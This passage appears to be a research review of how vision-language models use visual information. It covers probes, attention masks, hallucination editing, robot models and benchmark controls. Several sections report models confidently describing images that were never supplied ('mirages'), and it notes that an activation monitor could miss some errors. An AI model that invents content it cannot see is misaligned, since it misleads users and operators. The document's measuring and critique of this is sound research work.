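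Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested what the image values contain, mainly in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They used them to outline objects (segmentation) and to match points between pictures or video frames (correspondence), nearly always without training a probe. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the connector's output and on the original SigLIP encoder, which LLaVA-OneVision's developers had fine-tuned for their model. Higher scores are better:

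| Task | Connector output | Best image values | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining an object shared by several pictures | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining a named kind of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining a described object | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching parts of objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

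The average segmentation score rose until about layer 15 of 28 and then fell steeply. Correspondence improved mostly in layers 7 to 10. So by the middle layers, the values contain a fairly detailed record of where objects are and which of their parts correspond.

The advantage over the connector's output is probably smaller than it looks, because the table gives the highest score for each task among 112 sets of image values, four from each layer. Some of the 112 would beat the connector's output by chance.

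The original SigLIP encoder did better than the connector's output on all six tasks, so some visual information became harder to use before it reached the language model. The comparison cannot show whether the connector or the encoder's fine-tuning caused this.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues measured how much of this information the model leaves unused by comparing its answers with those read from its image values for the same questions. The model was wrong on 46.2% of 234 questions about art style, and on 33.3% of the 234 it was wrong while the answer read from the values was right. On 271 questions about visual similarity, the figures were 20.7% and 18.5%.

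These questions have only two options, so a random readout would be correct in half of the cases where the model was wrong. The readout from the values was correct in 72% of those cases for art style and 89% for similarity. If the values contained useful information in some cases and the readout was random in the rest, the model failed to use available information in about 20% of art style questions and 16% of similarity questions. These shares are still large, but smaller than the 33.3% in the paper's abstract.

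Matching parts of objects gave a different result. The model got 64% of 200 questions wrong, but the errors where the values gave the right answer made up only 7.5% of all questions. Most of these errors therefore do not fit the idea that the model had the right information and failed to use it.

### Keys that hardly change from image to image

Liu, Kamath and colleagues also looked for image keys that stay nearly the same whatever the picture shows. They computed each key's variance over 1,000 photographs. The variances formed two groups, centred on about 200 and 600, and the researchers called keys with a variance below 450 input-independent. In LLaVA-OneVision, 20 of the 32 image keys in the first eight layers were input-independent, as were 8 of 40 in the next ten and 14 of 40 in the last ten.

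If an attention head's image keys do not depend on the picture, the picture can affect where the head attends within the image only through the query. The keys would be the same whether a dog was on the left or the right, so they could not direct attention to it. The values at those positions can still vary with the picture but may be irrelevant to the question.

To test the effect on answers, Liu, Kamath and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to these keys. They measured performance on POPE with the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of objects present that the model finds:

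| Model | No change | Blocked in early layers | Blocked in middle layers | Blocked in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 78.1 | 65.1 | 77.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.9 | 69.1 | 82.4 | 89.2 |

The early keys are evidently necessary, but the late ones slightly harm performance. Blocking the late keys also raised LLaVA-OneVision's average score on four parts of MME, another yes-or-no test, from 173.3 to 179.0. Blocking the input-independent late keys gave better results than blocking the same number of late keys chosen at random.

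Liu, Kamath and colleagues conclude that the values for these late keys contain artifacts (patterns unrelated to the image), but the experiment does not show this directly. Blocking image keys also shifts a head's attention to the text, and an F1 score can rise just because the model outputs "yes" more often. Replacing the blocked values with their average over many pictures would be a better test, because it would remove their content without changing the attention weights.

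The gains are also too small to explain most of the gap between what the values contain and what the model answers. Adding text before the image also raised the values' score for matching parts only slightly, from 46.1 to 46.5.

### Attention to the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tested whether models also fail because they do not attend to the relevant part of the image. They used questions for which people had marked the region containing the answer, such as a line on a receipt. The models' deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

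They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch inside the marked region receives more attention than one outside it. A value of 50% means attention is unrelated to the region. After they selected the best tenth of each model's layers and smoothed out isolated peaks, the AUROC was between 79% and 85% in six models.

Their masking method uses this attention to edit the picture. It averages the attention from the selected layers, blurs the result into a smooth map m with values from 0 to 1, and changes each pixel to

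new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5m) × old pixel

An area with no attention becomes half as bright, while an area with the highest attention stays the same. The model then answers the question again from the edited picture. On four collections of questions about documents and text in photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models:

| Model | Original picture | Edited picture | Source of the mask |
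|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5% | 49.6% | Qwen2.5-VL |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4% | 54.1% | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4% | 78.4% | Own attention |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3% | 75.8% | Own attention |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6% | 61.2% | Own attention |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3% | 75.3% | Own attention |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3% | 83.2% | Qwen2.5-VL |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3% | 82.9% | Qwen2.5-VL |

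The average gain was 5.7 points. Telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed their scores by less than one point. LLaVA-NeXT 7B had the largest gain, 11.1 points, but technical problems led the researchers to take its mask from Qwen2.5-VL, so this gain does not show that LLaVA-NeXT 7B had located the evidence itself. The four models with their own masks gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

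Liu, Chen and colleagues say that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. The attention results support a weaker claim, that the models often attend to the right part of the image. A model can attend to the correct line of a receipt even when its visual tokens are too imprecise to distinguish a 3 from an 8.

The masks may also have helped by improving the visual tokens, because the vision encoder processes the edited picture, which has less distracting content around the text. Their success therefore does not show that the original tokens were good enough. Researchers could test this by keeping the original tokens and increasing attention to the marked region only inside the language model. If accuracy rose just as much, the original tokens must already have contained the answer.

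### Counts that a probe can read

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) looked for the correct count at the final token, where attention to the image no longer matters because the information is already there. They tested two InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models on four sets of synthetic images, each with one to nine coloured shapes on a white background. At every layer, they trained one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the model's own answer.

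A probe that predicted the count as a single number on a scale did poorly. The other three kinds of probe, including a logistic probe with a separate direction for each count, had F1 scores above 80% for the true count, and the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect. InternVL2-1B itself answered only 24 to 30% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 67 to 92% correctly. Guessing would give about 11%. The probes for the true count scored best in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer did.

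All the shapes had a fixed size, so the probes may have relied on the total coloured area to estimate their number. El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated their analysis on CountBench, a set of real images in which area should be less informative, and report that the findings hold there.

They explain the errors by a mismatch between the direction a probe uses to detect a number and the output direction for that number's word. In an invented example, the final token's activation has a component of 3 along the probe's direction for "five". This direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the output direction for the word "five", so the component adds 0.3 to that word's logit. A smaller component of 1 lies along a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to the output direction for "four" and adds 0.8 to that word's logit, so the model answers "four" even though the probe detects five.

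To test for such a mismatch, El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the weights of the probes for the true count with those of the probes for the model's answer. They extracted the main directions from each set of weights and calculated

alignment = (1/k) Σ ρᵢ

where k is the number of directions and each ρᵢ measures how closely a direction in one set matches the nearest combination in the other. The alignment is 1 if both probes use the same part of the activation and 0 if the parts are at right angles. It was close to 0 for the two non-linear kinds of probe and higher, but still limited, for the linear kinds.

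Low alignment is weak evidence by itself. An activation may represent the count in several of its many dimensions, so two probes trained to predict the same labels could also learn different directions. The alignment between two true-count probes trained from different starting weights would give a baseline.

The steering experiment tests cause and effect, although only in InternVL2-1B. El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the final prompt token's activation h to

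h + α (‖h‖ / √n) (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

where n is the number of dimensions, w_true is the logistic probe's direction for the true count and w_answer is its direction for the count the model had given. On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength. On two other sets it rose by 6 to 8 points. Random directions had no benefit and lowered accuracy at higher strengths, and very strong steering along the probe's direction also did harm.

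These results show that the probe's directions can influence the answer, but not that the activation already contained the right count, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction. The edits were also large. With 900 dimensions, for example, an α of 30 adds a vector as long as the activation, and the tests used values up to 65. Steering towards a randomly chosen wrong count would be a useful control. If the model then gave that wrong count as often as it gave the right one in the original test, the experiment would show only that these directions control the answer.

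*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) also attributes counting failures in transformers to the count being encoded in directions that the output step does not use. One of its remedies fine-tunes only nine rows of the output matrix. This can work only if the count has reached the final token, so it is a practical test of the explanation.

### Where the failures begin

The evidence that the language model fails to use available visual information is strongest for low-level matching. With DINOv2 as the vision encoder, comparing patch vectors directly, without any training, gave the right answer 82% of the time. The information was still present throughout the language model's layers, but the full model did no better than chance. LLaVA-OneVision's errors on art style and visual similarity also seem to come from the language model, after allowing for cases where the readout was right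 by chance.

In these tasks, the visual tokens contain the information, but the language model may never carry it to the final token or make the necessary comparison. Changing the output matrix would not help with either problem. In the counting experiments, the information seems to reach the final token but has too little influence on the choice of word, so a change near the output could be enough. Models use largely separate circuits to count in images and in text, so a fix for one may not work for the other.

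Other failures probably begin before the language model. SigLIP's patch vectors gave 24.8% accuracy on object affordance, no better than chance, so there is no sign that the language model received the answer in a usable form. The same may be true of most of LLaVA-OneVision's errors in matching parts of objects. A representation can also cause errors if it separates two concepts poorly. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language* (2026) reports that overlap between concept vectors correlates strongly with specific patterns of error. A language model that used overlapping vectors perfectly could still confuse the two concepts.

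## Answers given without an image

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. If the question mentions a cough and a fever, "pneumonia" is a reasonable guess even without the X-ray. The answer options can give further clues, and a model may have seen public test questions during training. High accuracy on questions about images therefore does not show that the model used the images.

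Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from diagnostic questions in two medical benchmarks. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA, another medical journal.

### What a 15-point difference measures

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with images and 65 right without them. The difference of 15 is the net gain in accuracy from supplying the images. It does not mean that the model used the image for only 15 questions. For example, the results could break down like this:

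| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with image | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong with image | 5 | 15 |

Adding the image corrected 20 of the model's answers and made five correct ones wrong. The model may also have used the image for many of the 60 questions it got right both with and without it, for example to confirm an answer that the text already suggested.

The same scores would also result if the image settled the answer for a share s of the questions and the model did as well on the rest as it does without images. Then

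s + 0.65(1 − s) = 0.80

and s is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%. The two scores alone cannot show whether this assumption is right.

The difference also depends on how a model responds to a missing image. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. Without it, GPT-5 got 37.7% right, compared with 20% for guessing, while GPT-4o got 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the better response, but it makes GPT-4o's accuracy drop more than that of a model that guesses.

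### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when an image is missing. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged the responses. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

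On average, the models answered questions about missing images more than 60% of the time. A lesson plan from the University of Virginia lists rates of 81% for GPT-5.1, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Without an image, Gemini-3-Pro described a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. When the prompt also told the models to rely on the visual evidence, most answered 90% to 100% of the time.

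Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing any images. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported normal results. However, they told the model in the prompt that there was one attachment, so the result is more relevant to a failed upload that the software still reports as an attachment than to a user who forgets to add the image.

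OpenAI had reported a much lower rate for GPT-5. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, GPT-5 with reasoning gave confident answers to 9% of questions from the CharXiv benchmark after the company removed the images, compared with 86.7% for the older model o3. The two tests used different questions and prompts, and probably different criteria for a confident answer. A mirage rate therefore applies to a model under particular conditions and may not predict how often the same model will invent an image in another product.

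### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without images. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the share for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

This ratio makes text look more informative than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 70% right with images would get about 50% right by guessing at random, which is 71% of its accuracy with images.

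Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on two benchmarks, which suggests that the model had learned patterns or answers from the public data.

To test how well a model can score using such patterns alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions therefore contain enough clues for a top score without any images. This does not show that the frontier models got their scores in the same way, since the text-only model was trained extensively on questions from this benchmark.

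### Leaving out the image or asking for a guess

In these tests, the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was missing and to guess, the model's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 academic subjects and rose in five.

Both prompts contained the same question and options, so the instruction must have changed how the model used them. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if an image were present can draw on hidden patterns it does not use when guessing.

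The lower accuracy is consistent with this idea but does not show why accuracy fell. The instruction may have made GPT-5.1 more cautious about choosing a specific diagnosis, or changed how long it reasoned. It also required a written reason, which the original prompt did not. Testing a prompt that required a reason without mentioning the missing image would show how much that requirement affected accuracy.

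### Removing questions that models can answer from text

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure meant to remove benchmark questions that do not require the image. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step, which the researchers did not use in this study, trains a text-only model to find more questions to remove.

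The procedure removed 74 to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. In the table, the percentages without images come from the reported numbers of right answers:

| Benchmark | Model | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 45% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
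| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. These figures contradict that for Gemini-3-Pro on two benchmarks. Adding images raised its accuracy by 37 points on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM, in each case more than its accuracy without them.

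B-Clean also removes many questions that require the image, because one lucky guess by any model is enough to remove a question. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions.

The MicroVQA results show how much this can matter. With images, GPT-5.1 got about 641 questions right on the full benchmark and 37 on the cleaned version, so it got about 604 of the removed questions right. Without images, it got 456 right on the full benchmark. It therefore answered at least 148 of the removed questions correctly only when it had the image, about four times the 37 it got right on the cleaned version.

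All three models got the remaining questions wrong from the text alone, so the text may well point to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is therefore weak evidence that it cannot interpret microscope images. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and use them only to compare the models used in the cleaning. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the models that swapped ranks on two benchmarks were at most two points apart after cleaning, well within the margin of error.

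*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter for text-only legal questions that is less sensitive to luck. One model answers each question eight times with the options in random order, and the filter removes the question if at least five answers are right. Random guessing among four options would get at least five right about 3% of the time. The paper reports results from other models, so the filter does not favour questions that the tested models happened to get wrong.

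### Later models and a possible cause

Newer models still answer many questions without a suitable image. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from another field. Their published mirage rates are shares of all inputs, including those with the right image, so the maximum is 75%. As a share of only the inputs without a suitable image, the rates were 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4.

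The models wrongly accepted only 15%, 16% and 24% of these inputs, respectively, when the prompt asked them to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. Part of this drop may come from the change in measurement. With the ordinary prompt, the judge looked only for uncertainty, so a model that confidently pointed out that the picture showed something else could still be counted as having a mirage.

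Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* by giving the judge a caption of the image the model had received. The rates were still between 45% and 88% across ten models, including some that Miah and colleagues had tested.

They attribute mirages to the training objective. With A as the answer, Q as the question and V as the image, the lowest possible loss for a model that ignores the image exceeds that of a model that uses it by

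H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image then raises the average loss by only 0.20, compared with 0.69 if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline them.

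Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models to answer questions when given the right image and to refuse the same questions when given a wrong or black image. This training followed an earlier stage that taught the connector to match images with questions, and it reduced mirage rates to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining mirages occurred with wrong images from the same field. However, the models also refused some questions even when given the right image. For one model, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs with different random seeds.

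### Probing for mirages when an image is present

A model that can answer without an image might also ignore an image it is given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, then ran every version with and without the image. They labelled a response to the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. Small changes in wording sometimes changed the label, which gave them pairs of responses to the same image and nearly the same question but with opposite labels.

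These labels do not show whether the model used the image. A model could correctly identify pneumonia from an X-ray, and its response would still count as mirage-like if it also guessed pneumonia without the X-ray.

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained linear probes on these pairs to predict the label from the activations in the run with the image. They tested the residual stream, MLP outputs, the combined attention output of each layer and the outputs of individual heads. As a baseline, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the response. Guessing would give 50%:

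| Model | Benchmark | Residual stream | Best attention output | Words of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 74.7% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 81.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 63.7% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 69.3% | 45.5% |

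The attention results are probably too high, because they are the best test scores among all heads and layers. The residual stream results clearly beat the text baseline on VQA-RAD but by only one to three points in two other cases, so the claim that the baseline cannot recover the signal is too strong.

Another probe used the difference between activations with and without the image and reached 97.4%. But the label depends on whether the model refuses to answer without the image, so this probe may only detect that refusal.

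Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. One is textual bias, where the model infers the answer from the question. The other is a spurious image, where the model forms an internal representation of visual content that is not there and answers from that. They think spurious images are more common on VQA-RAD, where the questions give few clues and the probes worked best.

The evidence for spurious images is indirect. A model could also answer a yes-or-no question because it is biased towards "yes", without representing any visual content. If the two causes had separate directions in the activations, training separate probes on questions that seem to need the image and questions that don't should have worked better, but it didn't. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by finding a direction for pneumonia using real X-rays,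 then checking whether that direction is active without an image and whether removing it changes the answer.

### Controls with missing, wrong and edited images

An evaluation needs a run without images to measure how much the text reveals. It should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since refusing because the image is missing is safer than guessing wrongly. It should also check whether the answer options make the correct one easier to guess. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options in the 175 NEJM questions with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20%, the level of random guessing. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. The original wrong options had therefore helped GPT-5 guess the answer when it had no image.

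Giving a model the wrong image tests whether it checks that the image fits the question. The most useful wrong images come from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray, because the model cannot reject them by type alone. They are also harder to score. Ahmed and colleagues found that two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with black images.

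Neither control shows whether the model can follow the image when the text suggests something else. For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. GPT-5 still chose the new answer about half the time, so it was often using the image. Its errors could come from memorised answers or from new images that were harder to interpret. Counting how often it repeated the old answer would help distinguish these explanations.

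Editing the original image, for example by removing a fracture from an X-ray, would change the difficulty less than replacing the whole picture. A question should then count as correct only if the model answers it correctly with both the original and the edited image. Apart from random variation, a model that doesn't use the image gives the same answer both times and scores zero, however well it predicts answers from the text.

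## Using internal evidence to correct and monitor deployed models

Tests with missing or edited images measure how often a model is wrong. An operator also needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong, usually without a correct answer to compare it with. An operator with access to the model's activations could try to flag a doubtful answer before the user sees it, or correct it. Most attempts concern hallucinations, which are claims about things the image does not show.

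### Detecting hallucinations

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues trained a transcoder for every layer of Gemma-3-4B. Each took about seven hours on one GPU, so computing time is not a serious obstacle for a model of this size.

They first tested whether transcoders can locate the part of an image responsible for a word in a caption. They scored each patch by how much its features contributed to the word's logit, then removed the ten highest-scoring patches. In their examples, this lowered the word's probability more than removing ten patches chosen with a sparse autoencoder. They show individual images but report no average effect, so the typical size of the advantage is unclear.

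As a control, the researchers paired photographs with questions that can be answered without the image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the ten highest-scoring patches hardly changed the answer. But removing any ten patches shouldn't change the answer to such a question, so the control is weak evidence that transcoders pick the right patches.

To detect hallucinations, Damianos and colleagues traced the computation behind 150 of the model's answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated. They described each trace with five numbers, such as the average distance between linked tokens and how much a single feature dominated, and trained a simple classifier on them. The AUC in the table is the same measure as AUROC and shows how well the classifier separates hallucinated answers from correct ones. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on hallucinated answers and the accuracy on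 correct ones.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a hallucination | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random guessing | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Five numbers from the trace | 0.60 | 0.68 |

With so few answers, the AUC of 0.68 has a margin of error of about 0.09. The classifier probably does better than chance, but it may partly be detecting length, because the feature that most influenced its predictions, token distance, also depends on how long the question and answer are. A comparison with the model's own output probabilities, which take almost no computation, would be more useful to an operator than a comparison with guessing. Damianos and colleagues do not claim that their classifier would outperform those probabilities.

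This detector would raise too many false alarms to be practical by itself. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 could mean that it catches 60% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 40% of correct answers. If 100 of every 1,000 answers contained a hallucination, it would correctly flag 60 answers and wrongly flag 360. The researchers intervened only on image patches and left the correction of hallucinations to future work.

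### Removing an object from the visual tokens

An earlier method, from *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024), both detects and corrects hallucinations. It applies the logit lens to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both with 7 billion parameters. It defines the model's internal confidence in an object as the highest probability that the object's word reaches at any visual token in any layer. If the probability of "chair" never rises above 0.05, for example, a chair in the caption is probably a hallucination.

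This separated real from hallucinated objects much better than the probability of the word in the caption did. The AUC rose by 45% in LLaVA and 50% in InstructBLIP. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the output probabilities must have scored poorly, at no more than about 0.69 and 0.67.

To remove an object, Jiang and colleagues edit every visual token h that has a positive component along t, the model's vector for the object's name:

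h′ = h − α (h·t / ‖t‖²) t

With α = 1, the edit removes that component exactly. They used 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, which reverses the component and pushes the tokens away from the object. In LLaVA, for example, a component of 2 becomes −5. Unlike MultEdit, the edit leaves the model's weights unchanged.

When the researchers used human annotations to pick out the hallucinated objects, editing removed 83 to 86% of them from the captions. It removed only 7 to 16% of the real objects they targeted, so a false alarm often does no harm. In a more realistic test on 500 new COCO images, the method had to find the hallucinations itself. The table gives the number of hallucinated objects in the captions:

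| Method of writing the caption | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely word at each step | 512 | 532 |
| Random sampling among likely words | 508 | 618 |
| Beam search | 564 | 583 |
| OPERA | 472 | 462 |
| Beam search with editing | 419 | 444 |

Jiang and colleagues report that editing gives reductions of about 24 to 26% compared with plain beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the best at the end. The reduction is about 17% compared with the best standard method for each model. For LLaVA, it is only 4% compared with OPERA, an earlier correction method that penalises certain attention patterns.

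When the edit strength, α, was high, the captions became nonsensical and also lost real objects. At the chosen values, the captions included slightly more real objects than before, but the scoring covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object, so it would miss invented objects of any other kind and wrong colours. The method also needs readable logit-lens output. Jiang and colleagues report similar performance on additional models, but later work found that logit-lens maps often work poorly on Qwen2.5-VL.

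### Training the visual tokens to name what they show

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki address this problem during training, with their extra loss that rewards visual tokens for decoding to the object in their patch. They measured hallucination with POPE's yes-or-no questions:

| Fine-tuning | LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE-style questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE-style questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
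| None | 86.2% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| With the extra loss | 92.4% | 93.9% | 87.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on about 160,000 questions of the same form produced more than half of the improvement in the first two columns. The last column is a better guide to performance on new tasks, because RefCOCO trains a model to locate objects from descriptions. In that column, fine-tuning with the extra loss scored 1.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, but only 1.1 points higher than the original model. Both datasets use COCO photographs, so the new questions were about a familiar type of image.

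In a test on other photographs, the models had to point to an object's centre. With the extra loss, LLaVA's median error fell from 13.6 to 9.2 pixels and Qwen's from 7.1 to 6.3. Accuracy on general questions about images also rose, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. POPE accuracy combines two errors, inventing an object and denying one that is present, and an operator would want to know the rate of each. The method also requires training images with boxes drawn around the objects, which may be hard to obtain for medical scans or factory parts.

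### Instructions to robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, and output movements for a robot. If the model ignores a word in the instruction, the robot can make the wrong movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studies two of these models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate action module produces the movements.

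Researchers took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and changed the instruction in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms, replaced them with more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" for "right"), named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. Then they patched activations in the action module from the run with the original instruction into the run with the changed one.

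The action module starts from random noise x₀ and moves it step by step towards an action x₁. During training, it sees mixtures

x(t) = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

and learns to predict x₁ − x₀. If the noise value for one joint is −1 and the right value is 3, for example, it should predict 4. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far the predictions were from those that would reproduce the original demonstration.

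Reversed directions had some of the largest effects, mostly in early layers. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This is worrying because a synonym should leave the movement unchanged, while an instruction about a missing object should probably stop the robot.

The experiments do not establish whether either robot would have followed the changed instructions, because no robot, real or simulated, carried them out. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that correctly reaches for the right plate instead of the left one from a model that reaches for neither, because both depart from the demonstration. The layers that Wulff and Cangelosi identify are therefore where the instruction influences the action, but not necessarily where a failure begins.

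Both models had also been fine-tuned on the ten tasks, so the scene alone may have been enough to identify the task. Wulff and Cangelosi cite a 2026 study by Grant and colleagues, which found that fine-tuned models of this kind rely almost entirely on vision. When the instruction was deleted, inserting visual activations restored nearly the same behaviour.

### Why tools for text models can mislead

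*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* explains why robot models are hard to study with existing tools. The tools rely on properties of text models, including a single residual stream, one matrix that converts activations into words, one run of the network per output and a target word that researchers can check. The guide lists seven of these properties and finds that robot models lack between two and six of them, depending on their design. The tools still produce plausible numbers for robot models, but those numbers don't mean what they would for a text model.

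The logit lens can rank words for an activation that the model uses to move an arm, but the ranking may be unrelated to the movement. Patching has a similar problem when a model refines an action over several runs, because later runs may undo or amplify a change made in an earlier one.

Wulff and Cangelosi used attribution patching for most of their analysis and checked its estimates against real patching in selected layers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5, where the estimate also had the wrong sign for reversed directions. Without the check, the π0.5 estimates would have looked as credible as the GR00T ones.

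They also found that reversing a direction had a large estimated effect on GR00T's output but hardly changed the overall arrangement of its activations. A monitor that looks for unusual activations could therefore miss a confusion between left and right.

### When removing a few neurons breaks the model

An operator might also want to switch off components that seem to cause errors. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) show in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* that this can go badly wrong. They ranked the neurons in two 7-billion-parameter models by importance and removed them in that order.

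Removing four neurons from the MLPs of LLaVA-1.5's language model, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, made the model output empty or repetitive text. For pictures of dogs, its perplexity (roughly the number of words it is choosing among at each step) rose from 2.2 to about 14,400. Removing the same four neurons had this effect for all ten kinds of object tested, while removing four random neurons had almost no effect.

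InstructBLIP collapsed only after Lu and colleagues had removed between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the object. This does not necessarily make it more robust than LLaVA, because they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone but also used gradients for InstructBLIP. They also acknowledge that their method may not find the smallest set of neurons whose removal causes collapse.

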